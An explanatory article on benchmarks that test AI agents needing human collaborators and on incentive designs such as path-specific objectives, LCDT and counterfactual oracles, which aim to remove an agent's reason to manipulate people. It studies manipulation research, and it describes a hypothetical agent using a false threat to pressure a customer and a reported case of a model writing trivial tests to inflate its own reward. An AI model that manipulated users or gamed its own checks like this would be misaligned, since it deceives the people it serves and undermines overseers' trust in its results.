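# Evaluating AI agents on tasks that require influencing simulated or real human collaborators

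## Tasks that an agent cannot finish alone

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, that can also act by calling software functions, known as tools. Most tests of agents use tasks the agent can complete alone once it has the request, such as fixing a bug in a program. A smaller group of tests uses tasks that require another person to do something first, such as supply a fact, press a button, learn a method, or agree to a plan.

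In phone support, an agent may need the customer to carry out the repair. For example, a customer named John Smith reports that his phone has shown "No Service" for a few hours. The agent can open his account record, but only he can see and handle the phone, which is in airplane mode and has a loose SIM card. The agent asks for his number, finds the account, and asks whether airplane mode is on and whether he sees any signal bars. Airplane mode is on, and he sees no bars. He switches it off at the agent's request but still has no signal, so the agent asks what the phone shows about the SIM card. It shows that the card is invalid. The agent asks him to take the card out and put it back, and the signal returns.

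John Smith, the customer, is himself a language model. His case was written for *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. The paper includes two runs of the case, one with him and one without a customer. In the run without a customer, the agent has all the tools, reads the phone's status directly and makes both repairs without talking to anyone. The other run shows how the customer adds difficulty. When he checked the network status, the phone immediately listed the SIM card as invalid, but he reported only what the agent had asked about, airplane mode and signal bars. What the agent could find out depended on how it asked, and it learned about the SIM card only two exchanges later.

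### The parts of an evaluation

The partner is the real or simulated person whose actions or answers the agent needs. The rest of the set-up comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025). The phone-support benchmark extends the retail and airline tasks from that paper.

The agent gets its tools and a policy, a document of rules such as "basic economy tickets cannot be modified". The partner gets an instruction that the agent never sees. In one retail task the partner is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only the return or only the exchange, she prefers whichever saves her the most money, but she wants to hear both sums. She is also in debt, sad today and very brief. In some evaluations the partner has tools too, an arrangement called dual control. John Smith, for example, uses his to switch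 off airplane mode.

The agent and its partner then take turns sending a message or calling a tool, and neither sees the other's tool calls. An episode runs from the opening request to the partner's closing signal, after which a program computes the score. For John Smith, the program checks only whether the phone is connected. For Mei Davis, it checks whether the shop's database matches the single correct final state and whether the agent's messages contain the two sums. The agent scores 1 if both checks succeed and 0 otherwise.

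This kind of scoring is fast and leaves little room for dispute about the outcome, but it records very little about how the agent reached it. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent could violate the policy by returning the water bottle without asking Mei Davis to confirm, and still score 1.

### Who plays the partner

A user simulator is a language model instructed to play the partner from a hidden description of goals and facts. In their survey *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI*, Balog and Zhai (2025) say that a simulator should be able to reproduce every action a specific user might take on a specific task with a specific system. They also ask for variation, including the occasional outlier, because evaluators who test a system only with a simulated average customer won't see its failures with other customers.

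The main attraction of simulated customers is their low cost. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model on both sides, Barres and colleagues paid about six cents per task for the simulated customer and nine for the agent, and one pass through all their tasks cost roughly $40. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) used real people instead, which took much more effort. It involved nine studies with 10,101 participants from crowd-work platforms, supervised by an ethics committee.

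Simulated customers also make tests repeatable. A tester can run John Smith's case fifty times, keeping the facts fixed and varying only the wording of the conversation, to learn whether one success was luck. The tester can also make him more anxious without changing anything else. A real customer can't repeat the test under the same conditions, because someone who has already reseated a SIM card knows the answer the second time.

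The idea of simulating users predates language models. In the 1990s, researchers working on spoken dialogue systems, such as programs that took travel bookings by voice, had too few recorded conversations to develop them on. *Quantitative Evaluation of User Simulation Techniques for Spoken Dialogue Systems* credits Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini with proposing the first statistical user simulation for evaluation, in 1997. It chose each user action from probabilities that depended only on the system's last action, so its replies often made no sense in the wider conversation. Later designs partly fixed this. *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* gave the simulated user a goal and a stack of things still to say. A system trained with this simulated user then recommended a correct bar, hotel or restaurant in 145 of 160 conversations with 40 real people.

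That is a success, but the people in it mostly had to state preferences and ask for an address, so it gives little reason to expect a simulator to react as a person would to a confusing explanation or a hard sell.

### Four kinds of influence

The simplest thing an agent needs from a partner is help, either a missing fact or permission. Even getting help takes some thought about the other person. In Barres and colleagues' materials, one airline customer wants the same flight that she took on May 10, but her hidden instruction lists the flight number among the things she does not know. She can't answer if the agent asks for it, but she can give her user ID, which the agent can use to look up the flight.

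Teaching or guiding is harder because the partner has to understand something before acting on it. One customer in the phone-support tasks is a 64-year-old retired librarian who is baffled by technical terms and, when asked to restart the phone, worries about losing precious photos. Confusion or worry can keep this customer from following a correct instruction. In tutoring, the goal is the partner's understanding, so Balog and Zhai list a learner's pace and prior knowledge among the things a simulator has to represent.

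An agent delegates when it hands over all or part of a job. Under the retail policy, the agent must transfer a customer to a human colleague if and only if its own tools can't handle the request. An agent can therefore err by transferring requests it could have handled, or by never transferring and leaving some customers without help.

Some tasks require the agent to coordinate with or persuade a partner who has their own aims and must consent to the plan. For example, a traveller asks to change a basic economy ticket. The rules forbid changes, but within 24 hours of booking the agent may cancel the ticket and buy another, so it has to propose this and get the traveller's agreement. Here both sides want roughly the same outcome. In other tasks the agent and customer compete, and Barres and colleagues mention negotiating a subscription as an example.

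### Influence and manipulation

All of this is influence in the ordinary sense, and most of it is as harmless as what good teachers do every day. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish persuasion from manipulation by the process used. Rational persuasion is open about its goal and offers facts and reasons, and it succeeds only if they hold up to the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses the listener's ability to reason by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception, or deliberately causing a false belief, is one form of manipulation. They treat coercion, which forcibly removes options, and nudging, which rearranges them, as separate categories. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) adds that manipulation is often covert, meaning the target may not realise how or why their judgement is shifting.

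Suppose the support agent tells John Smith that the phone is not reading his SIM card and that reinserting it may help. This is persuasion at most. If the agent instead falsely tells him that he will lose his number unless he reinserts the card within five minutes, he may well do the same thing. His phone works in both cases, so the program that checks for a connection gives both agents full marks.

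Philosophers dispute exactly what counts as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* allows that making someone feel guilty to change their mind might not be manipulative if what they wanted to do was seriously immoral. Counting manipulative cues is also a poor way to measure how much influence an agent has. Akbulut and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro model a covert goal and had it argue one side of questions about public policy, finance and health. The model changed what participants believed and did, but the number of manipulative cues in its messages did not consistently predict how much it changed them. Their measure of change also includes the effects of honest persuasion.

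### Agents that do not aim at people

An influence-aware agent chooses its outputs partly for the effect it predicts they will have on the partner. With the retired librarian, it might begin by explaining that a restart does not delete photos, because it expects a request alone to fail. An influence-blind agent chooses its outputs as if they had no effect on the partner, though they may still have one. For example, it might write down the right diagnosis because its training rewarded accurate diagnoses, and John Smith might read it and reseat his card.

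*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) raises the general concern that an AI system's reward often depends on what people do. A system that can easily influence people will therefore often have an incentive to change them, even if nobody programs that incentive in. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) give the example of a content recommender, which can score well by serving its users' tastes or by making those tastes more predictable. Rewarding the system for giving people the right preferences would require someone to specify which preferences are right. The paper instead proposes removing any incentive to steer preferences.

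Farquhar and colleagues call the protected part of the world "delicate state". It is hard to specify a reward for, and deliberate action can easily harm it. A person's political beliefs might be an example. The proposed agent may still shift those beliefs as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues rely on such accidental shifts being mostly harmless, and they admit that proving this for any given system is an open problem.

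Kumar and Garrabrant made a broader case in 2019 for more work on AI designs that don't rely on models of people. Much safety research instead has an AI system learn a model of human values from what people say and do. A system that has learned little about people would need to learn far more before it could trick them. The main objection is that such designs also have to give up human oversight of the system's reasoning, since a system under that oversight is likely to learn about its overseers. Giving up this oversight could reduce safety more than avoiding models of people improves it.

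Making an agent influence-blind limits what it can do, as the phone case shows. The agent can get the phone working only through John Smith's actions, but with no incentive to affect them, it has no reason to ask him for anything. Its accurate statements may be enough for him to sort out the rest, or hardly any phones may get repaired. If influence-blind agents lose a few percentage points of success, a cautious company could use them for customer support with little loss. If their success rate falls by half, few companies will use them, and the case for them has to rest on uses where manipulation would do the most damage. We can't tell from the argument so far which is closer to the truth, so somebody has to measure the capability gap, which is the success rate of an influence-aware agent minus that of an otherwise identical influence-blind one on the same tasks with the same partners.

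Current benchmarks are a start toward measuring the gap, because they have plenty of tasks that only a partner can complete. But the two runs of John Smith's case differ in whether there is a customer at all. To measure the gap, an evaluation must keep the customer in both runs and change only whether the agent takes its effect on him into account.

The result may also depend on how people are simulated. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) called the difference between simulators and humans the major limitation of training dialogue systems on simulated users, and *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) still found few direct comparisons of the two. John Smith's hidden instruction tells him to follow the agent's guidance even after a first attempt has failed, and to show no more than mild frustration. Tact makes little difference with such a patient customer, so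 an influence-blind agent may look almost as good as an influence-aware one. A simulated customer who gave in to any pressure could instead exaggerate the difference between the agents. It is unclear whether real customers using their own phones would produce the same gap.

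## What makes an agent influence-blind, and how the gap is defined

Measuring the capability gap requires an influence-blind agent for comparison, but it is hard to identify one from what it says. An agent might say "Please switch off airplane mode" because it predicted that John Smith would do it, or because support staff usually say it. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a similar problem with lying. When a language model gives a deceptive answer, the goal could have come entirely from outside the model, and no known experiment can settle whether it did. The formal work on influence therefore classifies agents by what they are built to maximise, which a designer can at least write down.

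### Incentives as paths in a diagram

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines incentives using causal influence diagrams, which consist of boxes joined by arrows that form no loops. One box represents the agent's decision, another represents its utility (the number it maximises), and the rest represent parts of the world. An arrow from one box to another means that the first directly affects the second. In John Smith's call, arrows run from the agent's message to Smith's next action, from that action to the phone, and from the phone to the score.

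An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if it can change its utility by way of that variable. To test for one, take the agent's best strategy and change only the variable, giving it the value it would have had under some other decision. For a variable $X$, utility $U$ and alternative decision $d$, the incentive exists if, under every optimal strategy,

$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}[U]$$

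given what the agent has observed. Here $U_{X_d}$ is the utility when $X$ behaves as if the agent had chosen $d$ and everything else follows from what it really chose.

Suppose a phone can't connect only because it is in airplane mode. John Smith turns airplane mode off 90% of the time if the agent asks and 10% of the time if it stays silent. The agent scores 1 if the phone connects and 0 otherwise, so its best strategy is to ask, for an expected score of 0.9. If the agent still asks but John acts as he would have after silence, the expected score drops to 0.1. The agent therefore has an incentive to control his action.

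The diagram is often enough to check for an instrumental control incentive, without the numbers. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive on a variable if and only if a chain of arrows leads from the decision, through that variable, to utility. Without such a chain, either the decision can't affect the variable or the variable can't affect utility, so the two sides of the formula are equal. Conversely, the proof takes any diagram with such a chain and fills in the details so that the incentive appears.

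A path therefore shows only that an incentive is possible, not how strong it is. If a customer ignores every message, the agent has no incentive even though the diagram contains a path.

The definition also excludes side effects. Suppose an agent is scored only on the accuracy of its diagnoses, and John Smith reseats his SIM card every time he reads one. No arrow leads from his action to the score, so the agent is influence-blind, even though it gets the phone repaired. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) formally defines intention using the same graphical test. Most people would likewise say that the agent caused him to act without intending to.

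### Path-specific objectives

Scoring only the diagnosis doesn't help a company that wants working phones. Everitt and colleagues suggest a different remedy for a system that recommends posts. They would reward it for predicted clicks instead of real ones, using a separately trained model of the user's original tastes. The system then gains nothing by changing the user's opinions, but it still has an incentive to show posts the user would like.

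Farquhar and colleagues turn this into a general method. They split the world into the delicate state, $Z$, and everything else, $S$. Leaving $Z$ out of the reward is not enough, because the agent could still change $Z$ in order to change $S$. John Smith's beliefs appear nowhere in the score, for example, but they affect what he does to the phone. The agent instead values each action $a$ as if the delicate state had gone the way it would have gone under a default action $\bar a$:

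$$U_{\pi,\,Z_{\bar a},\,a}$$

Here $\pi$ is the strategy the agent expects to follow afterwards. The delicate state responds to $\bar a$, and everything else responds to $a$. Farquhar and colleagues call this a path-specific objective because it counts only an action's effects along permitted paths.

The proof that this works starts by deleting every arrow that leads into the delicate state from the agent's actions or from the ordinary state. In this cut diagram, no chain runs from the decision through the delicate state to utility, so by Everitt and colleagues' result the agent has no incentive to control the delicate state. Utility in the cut diagram equals the formula above, apart from a constant that doesn't affect which action is best. An agent that maximises the formula in the real world therefore acts as if the cut diagram described that world.

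A toy example shows how this can reduce an agent's reward. An agent is trying to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1 and the short path gives 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can barge that person into the river. An ordinary agent does so and collects 10. If the person's position is delicate and the calculation holds it at "on the path", barging gains nothing and the agent takes the long path for 1. But if the person ends up in the river anyway, the agent takes the short path, because it responds to changes in the delicate state but has no reason to cause them. Similarly, an influence-blind support agent could use anything the customer volunteered.

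Farquhar and colleagues also simulated a recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Treating the users' preferences as delicate made those preferences drift more slowly, with no meaningful harm to accuracy. A recommender can do well by serving the tastes people already have, whereas an agent in the ice-cream task can do well only by influencing the person. Support calls like John Smith's look more like the ice-cream task.

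The designer also has to choose the default. The most principled option is to simulate what would happen under some trusted strategy. If that is too hard, the designer can use a rule for how the delicate state normally changes, or freeze it at its present value. In the recommender, all three options slowed the drift by similar amounts, though simulating a trusted strategy slowed it slightly more.

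### Three caveats

The recommender experiment also shows that the remaining side effects can be large. Its simulated users grow more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations shift their preferences, and accurate ones shift them faster.

Farquhar and colleagues call a delicate state stable if such side effects are unlikely to damage it. They compare a stable but manipulable state to a puzzle box, which comes apart under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. People's beliefs may not always be stable in this sense. For example, the posts that interest a user most might also radicalise them, in which case a recommender that aimed only to interest users would radicalise them without any incentive to do so. Farquhar and colleagues trace this problem to Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021).

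The quantity the agent is supposed to maximise is identifiable, meaning an experiment could reveal it, for one step but generally not over several, because the same event may affect the score along both a permitted path and a forbidden one. Suppose the agent resets John Smith's line at the network end. The reset helps the phone connect, which should count towards the score, but he also sees the signal bars flicker and starts pressing things, and the effect of that should be excluded. The formula combines the connection as it is after the reset with his behaviour as it would have been without one, and no trial with a real customer produces both.

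In a simulation, the designer can compute this by making further assumptions about how the person would have behaved. Someone could therefore use simulated customers to train an influence-blind agent, as well as to test agents. The trained agent would learn any mistakes the simulator makes about how people behave when left alone.

### How much of John Smith is delicate?

Let his next action be the delicate state and silence the default, with the same numbers as before. The agent values "turn off airplane mode" at 0.1, the phone's chance of connecting if he does what he would have done anyway. It gives silence and an insult the same value. If sending a message has any downside for the agent, such as taking time, the agent prefers silence.

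The influence-blind agent may still ask John Smith to switch off airplane mode. Its objective values every message equally, so the objective doesn't determine whether it asks. In a language model, habit probably does, since the training text is full of support staff asking customers to check airplane mode. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) observe in *MONA* that agents trained only on immediate reward can still follow longer plans, much as models trained to predict the next word can write coherent paragraphs. If habit leads the agent to ask, John Smith switches off airplane mode 90% of the time and the gap on this call is zero, but if the agent stays silent, the gap is 80 percentage points.

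Protecting all his actions is an extreme choice. The table shows whether three messages can still raise the agent's objective when the designer protects fewer of his actions.

| What the objective holds fixed | "Is airplane mode on?" | "Please switch it off." | "You'll lose your number in five minutes unless you do." (false) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| His preferences | Yes | Yes | Yes |
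| His preferences and beliefs | Only if he already knows | Only if he needs no convincing | No |
| Everything he says or does | No | No | No |

Protecting only preferences barely hinders the agent here, since John Smith already wants a working phone. The agent still benefits from asking him questions and giving him instructions. Unfortunately, it also still benefits from the false threat, which changes his beliefs but not his preferences. Protecting beliefs as well removes the agent's reason to lie to him, but also its reason to explain anything. It would reassure the retired librarian who fears for her photos only out of habit, and tutoring would be pointless because its purpose is to change the pupil's beliefs.

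The size of the gap depends partly on what the designer counts as delicate, so two studies that decide this differently can get different gaps from the same agent and the same customers. Farquhar and colleagues call this choice "a complicated ethical decision". Holding beliefs fixed is also difficult in practice, because the designer has to observe them at least partly, which is much harder than checking whether a phone is in airplane mode.

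### LCDT and counterfactual oracles

Two other designs hold people's responses fixed in different ways. Shimi and Hubinger's *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021) introduces "lonely" causal decision theory (LCDT). Like an agent using ordinary causal decision theory, an LCDT agent chooses the action with the best predicted consequences, but it first cuts the last link in every causal path from its decision to a decision by anyone else, including its own future self. It then predicts those decisions from its prior expectation of its own behaviour.

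The LCDT agent therefore bases its default prediction on what it usually says, rather than on silence. If it usually asks customers to switch off airplane mode, it predicts that John Smith will probably switch it off whatever it says this time. Like an agent that assumes silence, it expects its message to make no difference, but the two agents' other choices can differ. Resetting his line helps only if the phone is out of airplane mode, so the LCDT agent expects the reset to be worthwhile, while the agent that assumes silence expects little benefit from it. A gap measured against one kind of blind agent may therefore differ from a gap measured against the other.

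Shimi and Hubinger accept that their agent is severely limited and "cannot even ask a human to open a door for it". They intend it to predict what a trusted person or system would do and then do the same, which doesn't require influencing anyone. The cuts apply only when the agent makes a decision, so it can still learn how people really respond to it.

The design also works only if something labels the agents in its model of the world. If the model represents a person as many small mechanical parts, none of them labelled as an agent, the design cuts nothing and deception becomes an option again.

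A commenter on the post raised a different objection, using the example of someone flying a kite. The agent can burn the kite, but it must assume that this won't change what the person does next, so it predicts that they will keep steering a kite that no longer exists. Hubinger accepted such odd predictions because, in his view, LCDT only has to ensure that the agent never deceives. Any bad behaviour would then show up in training, where developers could correct it. The commenter replied that the agent would accept terrible effects on people in return for a tiny gain elsewhere, which could make it hard to train into anything acceptable. Hubinger proposed having the agent imitate a well-behaved system instead of pursuing goals in the world. That may work, but it doesn't help a company that needs the agent to achieve a goal, such as getting phones repaired.

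Ignoring the other side's reactions causes further trouble when that side is competing. Taylor (2016), in *maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, proposed a forerunner of path-specific objectives. A comment on it describes an opponent who always matches the agent's move, so the agent's true score is always 0. But an agent that treats the opponent's move as fixed expects to score 0.5 by choosing at random. An influence-blind negotiator could misjudge its offers in the same way.

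Counterfactual oracles are less drastic. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, begin with an oracle, an AI system that can only answer questions. If it always shuts down before anyone reads its answer, it gains nothing by manipulating its readers, but it gains nothing by being right either. Their solution is to hide the answer from everyone on a few random occasions, called erasures. An automated system then waits to see what happens and rewards the oracle for accuracy. On all other occasions the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer. The reward is

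$$R = I_E\,S(F,o)$$

where $F$ is the quantity in question, $o$ is the answer, and $I_E$ is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise. $S$ is a scoring rule that pays the most, on average, for an honest estimate. The best answer is therefore $\mathbb{E}(F \mid E)$, the expected value of $F$ when nobody reads the answer.

In one experiment, a small neural network predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If a prediction was published, the company made 70% of what it would have made otherwise, plus 60% of the prediction. For example, a company heading for a profit of 6, with a published prediction of 6, ended up with 7.8. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones, because it had learned to predict what profits would be if no prediction were published.

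A version for phone support might ask the oracle what is wrong with John Smith's phone. In the rare erased cases, a technician inspects the phone and the oracle is rewarded if its diagnosis is correct. In the rest, John Smith reads the diagnosis and decides what to do. The oracle therefore has an incentive to be correct, which the LCDT agent in the same position lacks, but no incentive to be clear. "SIM not seated" would earn the same reward as a patient explanation. The scheme also needs someone to carry out the checks, so a question about a medical treatment gets a useful answer only if someone tests the treatment in the erased cases.

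One commenter on the LCDT post says that both designs cut the chain between an answer and a person's decision, LCDT at the last link and the counterfactual oracle at the first. But neither design guarantees what a trained system will do. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (2023) argues that an oracle blind to all the effects of its predictions is unlikely to arise by default, and that counterfactual oracles are safer only to the extent that they produce this blindness.

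### Defining the capability gap

For a set of tasks $T$ and a group of partners $P$, the capability gap is

$$\text{gap}(T,P) = \text{success}(\text{aware},T,P) - \text{success}(\text{blind},T,P)$$

Both agents should start from the same language model, with the same tools, rules and number of turns. With a user simulator, "the same partners" can mean simulated users with the same hidden instructions. Real people remember the first attempt, so an experimenter would normally assign each person at random to one of the two agents and compare the agents' average results.

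Both agents must also be evaluated on the same score, the real one. Their own objectives can't be used because the blind agent's objective leaves out part of what happened. In the ice-cream example, the real score gives a gap of 9. The gap could be negative if an agent that tries to manage its customers annoys them more than one that just states the facts.

The choice of score matters more when an agent can influence the score itself. In one of Farquhar, Varma and colleagues' experiments, a model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program and earned reward for passing its own tests. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were trivial to pass, and it earned high reward but did badly on separate, high-quality tests. A model trained with their alternative method earned less of that reward but did much better on the separate tests. An influence-aware support agent rated by its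 customers could similarly raise its score by talking them into good ratings. Scoring the agent on whether the phone is connected avoids that problem.

Suppose an agent with all the tools and no customer repairs 90 phones out of 100. With customers, an influence-aware agent repairs 70, an influence-blind one 55 and a silent one 10. The capability gap is the difference between the aware and blind agents, 15 points. Comparing the aware agent with the silent one would give a gap of 60 points instead, and comparing it with the agent that had no customer would give a gap of −20. These invented figures show how much the measured gap can depend on the blind control, the condition an experiment uses in place of a true influence-blind agent.

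### Four blind controls

The simplest control is to remove the partner and give the agent all the tools, as in the no-customer run of John Smith's case. This measures how much harder a task becomes when another person has to do part of it. The extra difficulty includes the customer's mistakes, the longer conversation and the facts that only he can see, as well as any failure by the agent to foresee his reactions. The control is also a poor stand-in for a blind agent because it removes the person the agent is supposed to be blind to. An agent working alone will usually do better than an aware agent with a partner, while a blind agent should do worse.

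Removing the message channel keeps the partner but stops the agent from talking, so it measures the total value of communication. But an influence-blind agent would still talk, out of habit or because its training rewarded accurate statements, and some of what it said would help. Removing the channel therefore overstates the gap unless the blind agent's messages do more harm than good. The agent also loses the customer's replies, including his phone number.

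A fixed script avoids some of this, but its author presumably chose the words for their effect on customers, so the influence comes from the author instead of the agent. Limiting what an agent can say doesn't make it influence-blind either. Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can only pick from a list of safe answers, but people read its choice before it gets its reward. If it predicts which stock will do best, investors may buy that stock and make the prediction come true.

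Some experiments remove explicit partner modelling by deleting the instruction or component that makes the agent work out what its partner knows, wants or will do. The partner and the messages stay the same, so the comparison is fairer in that respect. But a language model may go on predicting people without being told to, and it still has the same incentive to influence them, which tends to make the gap look too small. The gap can also look too large, because the deleted component may have helped the agent by giving it more time to think, or by helping it understand what a customer meant by "the bars are gone", rather than by helping it influence him.

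An AI system can model people without having any incentive to influence them. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a proposed design called Scientist AI, whose predictor can forecast how an action would change the world but gains nothing in training by causing that change. Such a system might understand John Smith very well and still be influence-blind.

The control closest to the definition removes the training incentive to influence the partner. The experimenter trains one copy of a model on the real outcome and another on an objective that gives no credit for influencing the partner. A path-specific objective would remove that credit directly. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues describe a related training method, MONA, which rewards each step only for its immediate result and an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later, never for what actually happens later. They prove that this removes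 the incentive to control later states and rewards, but not the incentive to control the present state and the overseer's approval.

MONA would make a support agent only partly influence-blind. An overseer who knows about phones will approve of "switch off airplane mode" because she expects John Smith to do it, so the agent still learns to influence him in the ways she foresees. It no longer has a reason to find ways of influencing him that she doesn't foresee. Comparing MONA with ordinary training would therefore measure only part of the capability gap, and the result would also include any useful strategies unrelated to the partner that the overseer failed to recognise.

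Even a proper path-specific objective, which removes the incentive to influence people, doesn't remove the habits a model has already learned from human writing. A small gap could therefore mean that influence hardly matters or that the "blind" model still influences people as it did before. The gap may also reflect a difference in general skill, since one of the two copies learned from a less informative reward. Testing both copies on tasks without a partner would help reveal that difference.

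Choosing among trained agents by their results can also bring the incentive back by accident. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), which sets out formal requirements for the Scientist AI predictor, forbids both training the model on the real-world effects of its outputs and using those effects to choose among its saved versions. An experimenter who trained ten influence-blind agents and kept the one that repaired the most phones would break the second rule, because that agent might just be the best at getting customers to act.

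## Benchmarks with simulated customers

A blind control has to be run on tasks, and the best-known tasks with a simulated partner come from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. Its researchers released τ-bench in June 2024 and τ²-bench a year later, and Sierra announced τ³-bench in March 2026. All three pair an agent with a simulated customer and score what the agent gets done. Whether they can also measure the capability gap depends on how the customers behave, how the scoring works and what the comparison conditions change.

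### How a τ-bench task works

The retail half of τ-bench has 115 tasks and a database of 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The airline half has 50 tasks. The agent can access the retail database only through 15 tools, seven of which can change it. The tools are ordinary program functions, and the same call on the same database always gives the same result. They enforce some of the shop's or airline's rules. For example, a payment method missing from the customer's profile produces an error. Other rules exist only in the policy document. The airline's free baggage allowance depends on the passenger's membership tier and cabin, but the booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters.

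A GPT-4 model plays the customer, and the agent gets at most 30 actions, counting both messages and tool calls.

Mei Davis's case shows how the scoring works. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so she can't both return the water bottle and exchange the pet bed and office chair. The return saves her $54.04 and the exchange $41.64. She prefers the larger saving, so the return of the bottle must be the only change to the database. The agent's messages must also contain "54.04" and "41.64".

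Grading a task by its final database only works if the task has one correct ending, so the customer's instruction must be written carefully. If the instruction named no payment method, for example, the customer might choose a different one each time, and the final databases would differ. Yao and colleagues drafted each instruction, ran an agent on the task, read the conversation and removed any ambiguity they found. They ran every retail task more than 40 times and inspected those with few or no successes.

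The resulting customers have fixed wishes, which limits the kinds of influence that τ-bench can reward. An agent benefits from drawing out Mei Davis's preferences and getting her consent, but not from changing her mind, because a different choice would lead to a different database and a score of 0.

The best agent in the original experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4o and passed 61.2% of retail tasks and 35.2% of airline tasks. Its failures mostly had little to do with handling people. Yao and colleagues examined 40 failed retail conversations and attributed four to mistakes in the simulated customer's instructions. In over half of the other 36, the agent entered a wrong detail in a tool call or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. In a quarter it misapplied the rules, and in the rest it completed only part of the request. A few of these errors can cause a failure by changing the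 customer's decision. For example, a customer may cancel an order because the agent quoted the wrong price. The agent could avoid such failures by quoting the right price, without having to predict the customer's reaction.

### pass^k

A company that takes thousands of similar calls needs an agent that handles the same request correctly every time. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds at the same task in all $k$ independent attempts, averaged over tasks. If the agent succeeds at a task with probability $p$ on each attempt, it succeeds all $k$ times with probability $p^k$.

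The true success rate $p$ is unknown, so a tester runs the task $n$ times and counts $c$ successes. Using $(c/n)^k$ to estimate the probability that $k$ runs all succeed gives an answer that is too high on average. Suppose $p$ is 50% and the tester runs the task twice. The probability of two successes is 25%. The estimate is 100% when both runs succeed, which happens 25% of the time, and 25% when exactly one succeeds, which happens 50% of the time, so it averages 37.5%.

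A better estimate is the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs that contain only successes:

$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

The $k$ runs in any group are independent, so all $k$ succeed with probability $p^k$, and averaging over groups doesn't change the expected value. In the example with two runs, the only group of two contains both runs, and both succeed a quarter of the time, which is the correct value. If an agent succeeds in six runs out of eight, the estimate is 6/8 or 75% for $k=1$, 15/28 or 54% for $k=2$, and 15/70 or 21% for $k=4$.

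The rate at which pass^k falls also shows how an agent's successes are spread across tasks. If GPT-4o had been 61% likely to succeed on every retail task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. Its actual pass^8 was just under 25%, so it must have been very reliable on a good share of the tasks and much less reliable on others.

Part of the variation between attempts comes from the simulated customer. Language models have a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly they choose each word. Yao and colleagues set it to 0 for the agent, which makes the agent's output nearly deterministic, and to 1 for the customer. The database and both sets of instructions stay the same, so repeated attempts differ mainly because the customer phrases things differently.

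Suppose a customer volunteers an important detail in 80% of conversations, and the agent succeeds in those conversations and fails in the rest. The agent follows the same strategy every time, but its pass^1 is 80% and its pass^4 is only 41%. That may be fair, since real customers vary and a better agent would have asked for the detail. If the customer always volunteered it, the same agent would score 100% for any $k$. The τ²-bench experiments set the temperature to 0 throughout, so their pass^4 scores reflect less variation in customer behavior than the τ-bench scores do.

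The capability gap also depends on $k$. If an influence-aware agent succeeds 90% of the time on every task and an influence-blind one succeeds 80% of the time, the gap is 10 points at $k=1$, which compares ordinary success rates, but about 25 points at $k=4$, which requires four successes in a row.

### Customers with tools of their own

The retail and airline customers can only talk. In the telecom tasks of τ²-bench they also have a simulated phone, and Barres and colleagues model the interaction as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). It is decentralised because two players make decisions, and partially observable because neither sees everything. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and the players' actions. The state has three parts:

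$$S = S_{\text{agent's database}} \otimes S_{\text{customer's database}} \otimes S_{\text{history}}$$

John Smith's call involves his account, his phone, and the record of everything he and the agent have said and done. A tool call by either Smith or the agent can affect the other's side. For example, the agent can enable roaming on the account, which allows the phone to roam.

In a standard Dec-POMDP, the designer looks for strategies for both players that maximise a shared reward. Here the hidden instruction largely fixes John Smith's strategy, and the benchmark tests only the agent. To the agent, he is part of the environment, and he doesn't always turn its messages into the right actions on the phone. The formalism can distinguish an influence-aware agent from an influence-blind one, but the benchmark doesn't vary whether the agent is influence-aware.

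A program assembles the telecom tasks from small faults. Each fault has functions that create it, repair it and check the repair. For airplane mode, these functions turn the mode on, turn it off, and check that the phone is connected. The program sorts the faults into 15 groups, with mutually exclusive faults in the same group, and builds each task by taking at most one fault from each group. It then confirms that all the repairs together solve the task and that no smaller set of them does. This produced 2,285 tasks. Barres and colleagues selected 114 of them, each with two to nine faults.

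The simulated customer has 30 tools, half for inspecting the phone and half for changing it. When the customer uses a tool, a program supplies the result, and the customer only has to report it. Without tools, the customer would have to invent what was on the screen or find it in the instructions. The instructions forbid the customer to make up results, use a tool before the agent asks, or do several things at once.

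These restrictions make the customer more reliable but also very passive. John Smith never restarts his phone while waiting or tries a tip from a relative. The agent's success therefore depends much more on asking for the right action than on how it asks.

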